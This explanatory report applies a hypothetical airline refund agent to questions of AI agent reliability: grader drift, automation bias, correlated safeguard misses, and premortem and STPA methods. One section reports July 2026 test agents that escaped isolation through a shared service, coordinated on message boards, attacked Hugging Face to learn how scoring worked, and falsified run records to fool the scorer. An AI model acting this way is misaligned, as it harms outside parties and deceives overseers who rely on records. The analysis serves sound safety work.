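| Fault affecting Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August–5 September 2025 | 10 |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Storage fault in Claude Code | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to write less in Claude Code | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 |

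Anthropic explained that the changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) attributes this to staff using different builds from the public, the storage fault appearing only in sessions that had sat idle, and tests too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Stella Laurenzo, a user, audited 6,852 session files and found that the agent was editing code sooner and after less research. Anthropic's account fits the symptoms she reported but does not confirm all her claims.

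A drop of three percentage points is hard to detect even with a suitable test. If the refund agent's accuracy fell from 90% to 87%, the airline would need about 1,800 graded decisions from before the change and 1,800 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 from each period, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points. Grading the agent on the same requests both times would usually reduce the number needed, but it would detect only faults that those requests can trigger.

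### Changed measurement

A quality score depends on who gives it as well as on the agent. Suppose an analyst grades the refund agent's decisions every month and, by her standard, the share that pass rises from 84% in March to 90% in August. In May, a stricter colleague who passes 12 percentage points fewer of the same decisions takes over half the grading. The August average is ½ × 90% + ½ × 78% = 84%, the same as in March. The grading has become six points harsher on average, which hides the agent's six-point improvement.

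Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found almost exactly this in the records of Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched recordings and scored them on nine aspects, such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. Across 2,576 recordings, the raw average rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is no visible trend at all. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores of individual interviews are spread.)

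One reviewer scored the recordings alone until 21 May, when a second joined and took roughly half of each batch. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. Because both were watching the same agent in the same period, the gap reflects a difference between the reviewers, not a change in the agent. After adjusting for this gap, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's score rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month.

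The arithmetic for any two dates is simple:

change in raw average = change in agent + change in reviewer mix

Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48. The stricter reviewer scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%) in the August batch, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. This left a rise of 0.14, or 0.13 in the published figures, which use unrounded numbers.

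The result does not depend on the adjustment, because the first reviewer scored part of every batch and her scores alone rose by 0.124 a month. However, both reviewers could have grown more lenient over the period. The job candidates also changed, with more applying for software roles and fewer coming through referrals. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which separately supports the direction of the trend.

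The second reviewer was far stricter on delays, about the same on frozen video, and more lenient in flagging critical failures, such as sound and picture drifting badly out of step. Subtracting a fixed amount from a lenient reviewer's scores would therefore not have solved the problem. The adjusted average also hid a rise in critical failures. After a software release in April, the overall score improved for several weeks while more interviews went badly wrong. The estimated rate of critical failures climbed from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May before falling to 2.5% in August.

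Like OpenAI's expert testers, the reviewers noticed something that the nine-part checklist did not cover. Their overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 on a version that the firm was testing before release, while the checklist scores barely moved.

Reviewer drift can affect automatic graders too. If the airline uses a language model to grade refund decisions and the vendor updates that model, the grading may change as it would with a new reviewer. Scores also depend on the unit of counting. At Emory, the new sepsis model scored 0.90 when judged once per hospital stay, but 0.76 when judged on every prediction it made during the stay.

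### Carrying a result to a new setting

Some parts of a test result hold up in use better than others. The second sepsis model ranked patients by risk about as well at the four health systems (0.82 to 0.92) as in Epic's own tests (0.83 to 0.86). The right alert threshold did not carry over, and neither did the share of alerts that were correct, which ranged from 13% to 26%. All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so Wong and colleagues offer no evidence about how it performs at a hospital that installs it untuned.

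Suppose the airline buys a regional carrier and wants the agent to handle its refunds. If the airline has scored the agent separately on each type of request, it can recalculate the average for the new carrier's mix, as with the partner bookings above. This is enough only if the agent does as well on each type at the new carrier as it does at the airline. The airline needs new test cases for types that were missing from the old test and for any shortcuts, like the one about attachments, that the old test could not have exposed.

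The strongest evidence would come from a silent trial, in which the agent decides the new carrier's live requests but staff make the actual decisions. This would test the model, the carrier's data and the passengers' actual wording together. The airline should define a correct refund by its own rules, because a test that is accurate by the vendor's definition can still fail to measure whether refunds follow those rules. It should also have two people grade some of the same decisions, including at least one who graded the original test. Otherwise it will not know whether a different score is due to the change of carrier or the change of grader.

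Local trials cost money, and a small company may never see enough cases to detect a modest drop in performance. An editorial on the 2021 sepsis study, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, urged health systems to employ people who can do this work. It also warned that more complex models may be impossible to validate locally, which would put more responsibility on developers to publish how their models perform. This warning seems right for rare failures, since one buyer will seldom see enough of them to measure their rate. It is less convincing for ordinary accuracy, because a silent trial needs only the agent's decisions, not access to its inner workings.

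The evidence also becomes outdated. The largest jump in the interview agent's scores came in late May, seven weeks after the last software release, and nothing in the firm's log explained it. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the cause was an unrecorded change, a vendor update under the same model name or a different mix of candidates. They estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether there had been a change as large as the biggest one caused by a release. With only 14 batches of data, the true figure could be anywhere from one to 21 weeks, and the estimate applies only to that agent. The airline could estimate the figure for its own system by grading a sample every fortnight for the first few months, even when nobody reports a change.

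## When safeguards are taken to catch what goes wrong

The airline could expect its agent to make mistakes and still deploy it, trusting the employee and the automatic check to stop the bad decisions. This fourth premise assumes that the employee will notice wrong decisions and that the check will catch the errors she misses. If the airline tests the agent in a closed environment and reads the log afterwards, it also assumes that the environment is really closed and the log is accurate.

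### Whether a human reviewer notices errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to aviation, where automation turned much of a pilot's work from flying into monitoring. People who monitor a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing, and the refund reviewer's job is also to monitor one.

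*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated drone strikes that tested how far people would follow worthless advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

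| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Share who changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random advice could do this much damage because the participants were usually right. A robot that disagrees at random with someone who is right 72% of the time is wrong in 72% of those disagreements, so participants would have done best to ignore it.

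Deferring to the robot was reasonable given what participants believed. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and nobody told them how they were doing. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. But they were wrong to think the robot was competent without evidence, even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

The participants were students and online volunteers, and the task did not resemble real military targeting. The experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show that people defer more to machines than to other people. People may also trust machines less on moral questions than on visual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could judge right and wrong. This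 finding comes from the participants' own written explanations, however, and they may have underestimated how much the advice affected them.

Pearson and colleagues compared AI guidance with human guidance by asking 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face was shown with guidance that was right half the time and supposedly came from either an AI system or other people. Participants agreed with the AI guidance on 48.4 faces on average and with the human guidance on 46.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy was 66%, about the same as the 67% of an earlier group that had no guidance.

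This average hides two effects that cancelled out. Participants were right about 76% of the faces when the guidance was correct and 57% when it was wrong. Compared with the earlier group, correct guidance raised accuracy by about nine percentage points and wrong guidance lowered it by about ten. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it more often when it was correct. But people who ignored the guidance would also agree with it more often when it was correct, because they are right more often than not. The nearly equal gains and losses suggest that participants could hardly tell correct guidance from wrong guidance.

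Pearson and colleagues also found that, among participants with AI guidance, those who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. In the group with human guidance, trust in other people made no such difference. An airline might therefore be unwise to give the reviewing job to the agent's keenest supporter, though a correlation in one experiment is weak evidence for a staffing rule.

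### Cognitive surrender

A person who can ask an AI system for the answer may stop working on the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

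Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT on each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

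When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure probably overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and those who asked for help may have been stuck. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage.

Shaw and Nave then tried to change how much people deferred. A 30-second time limit made people less accurate overall, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. In another experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

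| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given payment and feedback became more discerning, not just more suspicious, since they also followed correct advice more often. Even so, they accepted most of the wrong advice, and a faulty chatbot left them much less accurate than they were on their own. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which helped. This matters to the airline because it can easily pay its reviewer a bonus but may not find out for weeks, if ever, that she approved a wrong refund.

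Professional penalties do not guarantee careful checking either. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database of AI errors, including citations of nonexistent cases, that courts dealt with in more than 1,400 cases over three years. The database leaves out filings in which lawyers caught the errors, so it can't show how often they fail to check.

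### When review helps

A reviewer can make an accurate system worse even if she overrules wrong decisions more often than correct ones. Suppose the airline's reviewer overruled 42.3% of the refund agent's wrong decisions and 7.8% of its correct ones, as Shaw and Nave's paid participants did. If the agent got 900 of 1,000 decisions right, she would correct about 42 of the 100 errors but reverse about 70 of the correct decisions. Accuracy would fall from 90% to about 87%. At these rates, review raises accuracy only if the agent is right less than about 84% of the time. The airline might still want a reviewer who could spot payments to strangers, even if she wrongly refused some small claims.

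Doctors reviewing medical videos show a similar pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 doctors examined 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The table covers the cases in which a doctor made a diagnosis alone and then again with AI advice.

| AI advice | Doctor's first diagnosis | Cases | Correct final diagnoses |
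|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 |
| Right | Wrong | 240 | 86 |
| Wrong | Right | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 |

Review worked in the third row, where doctors kept 50 of 70 correct diagnoses despite wrong advice, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, while the AI system alone was right in 85% of these cases. Roser and colleagues suggest that trusting the system every time would have corrected around 16% more cases. Their counts imply a net gain of about 11 percentage points, because the doctors would have lost the 55 correct diagnoses they made when the system was wrong.

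The doctors were still harder to sway than the participants in the drone simulation. They changed their diagnosis in 34% of cases when the AI system contradicted them, compared with 58% and 67% in the two drone experiments. One likely reason is that the doctors could watch the video again, while the drone participants had to remember a brief image. Training in the field may also have helped, but extra expertise made no visible difference. When the advice was wrong, the four experts kept 13 of 18 correct diagnoses (72%), and the other doctors kept 37 of 52 (71%).

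People who read a task carefully before consulting an AI system also tend to catch more of its errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used the answers to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who let few errors through tended to read the task closely at the start and to work more independently once they had checked an answer. Those who let many through often copied whole sections. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but accepted the error anyway. The study does not show that making careless people read the task first would help them catch errors, since careful people may do both.

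Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see AI advice, or showing the advice only on request. Both ideas have some support from other research, but neither seems sufficient. Deference was high in the drone study, where participants had already committed to an answer when the robot disagreed, and in Shaw and Nave's study, where participants saw advice only if they asked for it.

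For refunds, the better-supported measures are to give the reviewer the booking and the fare rules, so that she can work out the answer herself, and to tell her promptly when she is wrong. The airline could add known errors to her queue and tell her when she misses one. It would also learn how many she misses, which it needs to know before deciding whether a second safeguard is enough.

### Whether safeguards miss different errors

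Originally, the employee reviews large refunds and the automatic check screens the rest, so each decision gets only one safeguard. Suppose the airline now applies both to every decision. In tests, the employee misses 20% of the agent's errors and the check misses 5%. If their misses are independent, 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of errors get past both.

Independence means that an error which gets past the employee is no more likely than any other to get past the check. This is false if some errors are hard for both to spot. Suppose one error in ten looks plausible, such as a claim backed by a forged doctor's letter with the right dates. The employee misses 80% of these errors and the check misses 50%. The overall miss rates can stay the same while four times as many errors get past both as would if the misses were independent.

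| | Plausible errors | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the agent | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Employee misses | 80 | 120 | 200 (20%) |
| Check misses | 50 | 0 | 50 (5%) |
| Both miss | 40 | 0 | 40 (4%) |

The general formula adds a term to the simple product:

share that both miss = r × c + cov(r, c)

Here r and c are the average miss rates of the employee and the check. The covariance, cov(r, c), measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from one type of error to another. In this example it is 0.03, so the total is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. The calculation assumes that misses are independent within each type. If the employee missed every plausible error that the check missed, 50 would get through.

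The averages can also mislead an airline that wants to improve. Training that stopped the employee from missing any ordinary errors would cut her overall miss rate from 20% to 8%, but the same 40 errors would still get through. Training that halved her misses on plausible errors would cut her overall rate only to 16%, but only 20 errors would get through.

The airline has to give both safeguards the same known errors and count how many get past both, because testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. It also needs many errors, because with only 100 it would have to distinguish between an expected one error getting past both and an expected four.

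Safeguards often share a source of information. If the employee and the automatic check both use the outdated fare table with the $100 cancellation fee, they will approve every wrong deduction. One safeguard can also influence the other. When the robot in the drone simulation agreed with participants, they kept their answer about 98% of the time, and their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the agreement was random. An employee who sees that the check has passed a refund may likewise review it less closely, so the airline should hide the check's result from her until she has decided.

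Language models may also make the same mistakes, which matters if the airline uses one to check the agent. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors. The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when from different developers.

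Buying the check from a different vendor may therefore help less than the airline expects. But the 60% figure describes older models and covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not give the rate at which two models would both fail on refunds. If the only choices are to pay or refuse, two wrong decisions always match, so the airline would need to measure how often the agent and the checking model are wrong about the same request.

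### How test agents escaped isolation in July 2026

Isolated test environments are a safeguard because they limit what a failing system can reach. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of such environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour, and their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

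OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But all the agents could install software through the same internal service, and some that were stuck on their tasks found a way to use it to leave messages for others.

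About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which reached parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

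The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score. They already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

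Several assumptions failed during the incident and the weeks before it.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents in separate environments cannot communicate. | They shared a software service that did not keep one user's activity hidden from another. |
| Agents without internet access cannot get online. | The same service had outside access, and agents reached the internet through it. |
| Staff who see a warning will stop the test. | Responders traced an alert on 27 June to the agents but advised that the test could continue. |
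| Closing the known routes restores isolation. | OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, and agents had a new message board by 8 July. |
| An agent with an impossible task will simply fail. | Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. |
| The record of a run shows what the agent did. | About 7% of the records that METR examined contained false entries. |

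The barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet both depended on the same service, so they were not two independent safeguards. OpenAI's technical report says that many of the agents' environments also used the same login for that service by design. One of the report's lessons from the incident is to make security controls independent of one another. The employee and the check that used one fare table had the same problem, but here a single weak point affected more than a thousand agents.

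Communication also made each discovery more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, which gives a 70% chance that at least one will find it. If the agents are isolated, an average of 1.2 will escape. If they can communicate, the first to succeed can tell all the others, so the low rate for a single agent is a poor predictor of how many will escape.

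Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents began leaving one another notes in May, and later that month an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the software service caused an outage. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so the agents' behaviour was not yet a visible failure, meaning one that somebody able to act has noticed and recognised. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

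The evidence about the agents is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. METR took no payment and had access to the messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs. But its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, so the history of missed warnings comes largely from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack, but the test ran without them.

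### Whether records are accurate

The false records matter because investigators normally use records to find out which other safeguards failed. In at least 96 of the records METR examined, an agent had disguised one action as another. All the examples METR found were small tests, and the preparations for them were still visible in the records. The agents' written reasoning indicated that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators, but a false entry could mislead either.

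The true number is probably higher. The records were too long for three people to read in full, so METR used AI models to search them. Those models missed some false entries, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. METR blames the misses mostly on the complexity of the tampering and says it can't rule out larger falsifications that it missed. Its search also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents. There is no evidence that this caused the misses, but a different model would have been a more independent check.

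The airline could similarly assume that its tests are isolated from the live system and that its records are accurate. A test copy of the refund agent might share an email account with the live system and send refusals to real passengers. If the agent writes its own log, an employee who reads it sees only what the agent recorded. She could find a refund that the agent paid but logged as refused by comparing the log with the bank's list of payments. The bank's list would not show whether the agent had checked the passenger's identity first. To check that, she would need a record that the identity system keeps and the agent cannot edit.

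## Finding assumptions before an incident

An airline can check in an hour whether its fare table is outdated, but only if someone thinks to check. Three methods can help people find untested assumptions like this before launch. In assumption-based planning, they ask what must be true for the written plan to work. In a premortem, they imagine that the project has failed and write down why. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who controls what.

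### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer rely on extending current trends. RAND's original 1993 report defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. The method has five steps:

1. List the assumptions in the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers.
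3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening or failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which protect the assumption.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

RAND's later book illustrates the last two steps with the example of needing an unreliable car for a dinner date. Taking the car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

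Finding the assumptions, the first step, is hard because planners seldom write them down. The 1993 report suggests working backwards from the plan's choices and asking what would have to be true about the world for each one to make sense. Another sign of an assumption is that the plan depends on something but never discusses what to do without it. When RAND's analysts studied an Army doctrine document, they and its developers agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated in the document.

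In the airline's plan, the employee reviews only refunds above $500. This is sensible if errors on small refunds are scattered and cheap. But suppose someone posts a video showing how to word an invalid $80 claim so that the agent pays it, and 5,000 people copy the wording. The airline would lose $400,000 without the employee seeing any of these claims. The automatic check might pass them all, because each looks ordinary on its own.

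The plan therefore assumes that no single trick will spread among small claims. The table shows how the airline could handle this assumption and two others over the next year.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trick spreads among small claims. | Payments under $500 rise by a fifth in a week. | Require evidence for every claim. | Cap total daily payments. |
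| The vendor will announce model changes. | Answers to a fixed set of requests change more than usual. | Put advance notice in the contract. | Keep staff trained to take over. |
| The employee can keep up with large refunds. | Her queue exceeds one day's work. | Hire a second reviewer for the summer. | Hold large refunds until someone has reviewed them. |

If small refunds normally total $10,000 a day and the cap is $15,000, the trick can add at most $5,000 a day to what the airline pays. A storm that cancels many flights would also push refunds to the cap and delay valid ones, so someone must be able to raise the cap quickly.

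The method is well suited to changes outside the system, such as new behaviour by passengers or vendors. RAND's evidence for it comes mostly from its own projects. In late 2000, for example, its analysts pointed out that a manufacturer's plans seemed to assume a continuing economic boom. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. Dewar writes that a typical application finds at least one or two unstated assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, but acknowledges that prevented surprises are hard to count.

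### The premortem

People often notice a problem with a plan without mentioning it. McDermott (2023) describes a workshop where the psychologist Gary Klein gave participants time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, even though McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events.

Klein's premortem is meant to make such doubts easier to voice. The leader presents the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason it might have failed, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness or for political reasons. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

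In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. During the premortem, someone who had said little until then pointed out that the algorithms would run poorly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

For the refund agent, the reviewer might write, "I approved everything after four o'clock because my bonus depended on clearing the queue." A planner working from documents would probably miss this, because the plan records only that she reviews large refunds. An STPA diagram would include her, but an analyst wouldn't know about the bonus unless someone mentioned it.

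The airline should imagine more than one kind of failure. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt for language models with two scenarios, one in which a forecast was far too high and one in which it was far too low. The airline could likewise suppose that the agent paid far too many claims, and then that it refused far too many. A team worried about fraud might otherwise overlook passengers who accepted a wrong refusal and never complained.

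The best-known evidence for premortems is weaker than people often suggest. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain an event. Those who imagined that it had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than those who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, so the extra ones may have been bad. Klein's 2007 article in the Harvard Business Review nevertheless describes the result as a 30% increase in the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

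Later experiments tested the premortem itself. Collins describes a 2010 study in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott also found that confidence fell more among students who did a premortem than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. They found no significant difference between premortems done alone and in groups, but with only 43 students they could easily have missed one. Lower confidence is useful only if the students were overconfident, and neither result establishes that they were.

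In a more informative 2016 experiment, which Collins also summarises, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan, based on a real project, to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams had 45 minutes to identify risks by either brainstorming or a premortem. Expert judges, who did not know which method a team had used, found more creative and plausible risks on the premortem teams' lists. These teams also identified more of the serious problems that the original project had missed.

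Premortems have been less thoroughly tested in ordinary work. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Energy Department sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them favourably, based largely on the risks they identified. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and that participants may use them to water down a plan, so they held theirs in a small trusted group and kept no written record. This may encourage frankness, but it leaves no list of assumptions to monitor later.

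### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines the four steps in the handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. Analysts define the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could cause each unsafe action.

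For the refund agent, the losses might be money paid wrongly and money that passengers never receive. In the diagram, managers set the agent's limits, the employee releases large refunds, and the agent instructs the payment system. Other arrows show the feedback each of them gets, such as the bank's confirmation of a payment. The diagram also shows where feedback is missing. If the vendor can change the model but no arrow runs from the vendor to the airline, nobody at the airline will know when to retest.

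The analysts then consider four ways each control action can be unsafe. The table shows them for the instruction to pay a refund.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed. | The agent closes a valid claim without paying. |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard. | The agent pays a stranger. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The agent pays after the passenger has recovered the money another way. |
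| It stops too soon or continues too long. | The agent pays one member of a family of four and closes the case. |

Finally, they ask how each unsafe action could happen. In the case of the late payment, a passenger waits ten days while an $800 claim sits in the employee's queue, then asks her card company to reverse the charge. The card company returns the $800 and notifies the finance department, which has no link to the refund system. The employee then approves the claim, which is valid, and the agent pays another $800. Everyone has followed the rules, and a safeguard caused the delay. A planner might miss this because card companies aren't in the refund plan. A premortem might reveal it, but only if someone from finance took part.

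Analysts can turn a hazard into a safety constraint by stating what the system must not do. Here, the agent must not pay a claim until it confirms that no other payment has settled that claim.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with two older methods to see whether it finds more. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine each part and ask how it could fail. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings.

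| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported safety requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The first row measures each method against everything the groups reported, so it can't show how many requirements all three methods missed. STPA's lead over FMEA nearly disappears when measured per hour, at 23% of the reported requirements against 21%. But sessions lasted only two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time. The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, and experts might get different results.

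Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aviation process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. The STPA analysis included hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially in software, human behaviour and operations. Leveson developed STPA, so the comparison is useful evidence but not an independent test.

Researchers have since applied STPA to AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a case in which a model's abilities exceed those its safeguards were designed for. The resulting constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The airline would face a small version of this problem if an update let the refund agent rebook flights while the automatic check still covered only payments.

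*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines STPA with software rules about where information may flow. The airline could let the agent take a payee's account details only from the original booking, so that instructions hidden in an attachment could not redirect a refund even if the agent failed to detect them.

STPA takes a lot of work, and language models could help by drafting unsafe actions and scenarios. But the drafting tool then becomes another system that people may trust without checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and identified hazards including unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved errors.

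*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends an older method, FMEA, to causes such as changed data formats, unclear escalation paths and poor change control. A team that already uses FMEA might therefore gain more from adding questions about such causes than the 2015 experiment suggests.

### Finding hazards and preventing incidents

Most of the evidence for these methods concerns what people write down or how confident they feel. To prevent an incident, people must identify a hazard that would have caused one, act on it, and choose a remedy that works. Dewar's book describes a group of US officers who tried in 1940 to identify events that could lead to war. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed the idea.

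A longer list is not necessarily more useful. Fixing one hazard that would cause an incident every year prevents as many incidents as fixing ten that would each cause one every ten years. RAND's 1993 report calls 2,000 important assumptions clearly too many, but advises planners to shorten a list only with the agreement of the organisation's leaders. This is good advice because dropping an assumption from the list can mean accepting a risk.

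Showing directly that a method prevents incidents would take a large study. If 2% of similar deployments had a serious incident each year and a method halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 deployments with the method and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting the hazards people identify in a two-hour exercise is much easier.

An organisation can at least test whether its decision-makers understand their own list of assumptions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises for this. In one, an expert prepares changes that the decision-makers have not seen, such as halving the capacity of a human overseer, and they predict which safety claims would weaken. In another, they look for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis. An airline manager who can't say what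 would happen if the reviewer's hours were halved probably won't react when the reviewer's queue reaches the length set as a warning sign.

### Signposts and invalidation lists

A signpost shows that an assumption may be failing, but the evidence can come late. The airline might have to grade thousands of decisions to detect a small fall in the refund agent's accuracy. An invalidation list avoids this delay by naming changes that void an earlier assurance, even if no one has seen performance get worse.

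*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes such a list as part of an "Agent Reliability Profile", a document that records what an organisation claims about one deployed agent and the evidence for it. Changes that would normally void a profile include a new area of use, more consequential actions, the removal of a critical control, and a model update that could alter tested behaviour. Other changes require only partial retesting, and some have no effect. The airline might sort its own changes like this:

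| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The agent may now rebook flights. | The assurance is void. |
| The vendor replaces the model. | The assurance is void. |
| The airline drops one cancellation fee. | Staff retest the affected fares. |
| The refund page gets a new logo. | The assurance stands. |

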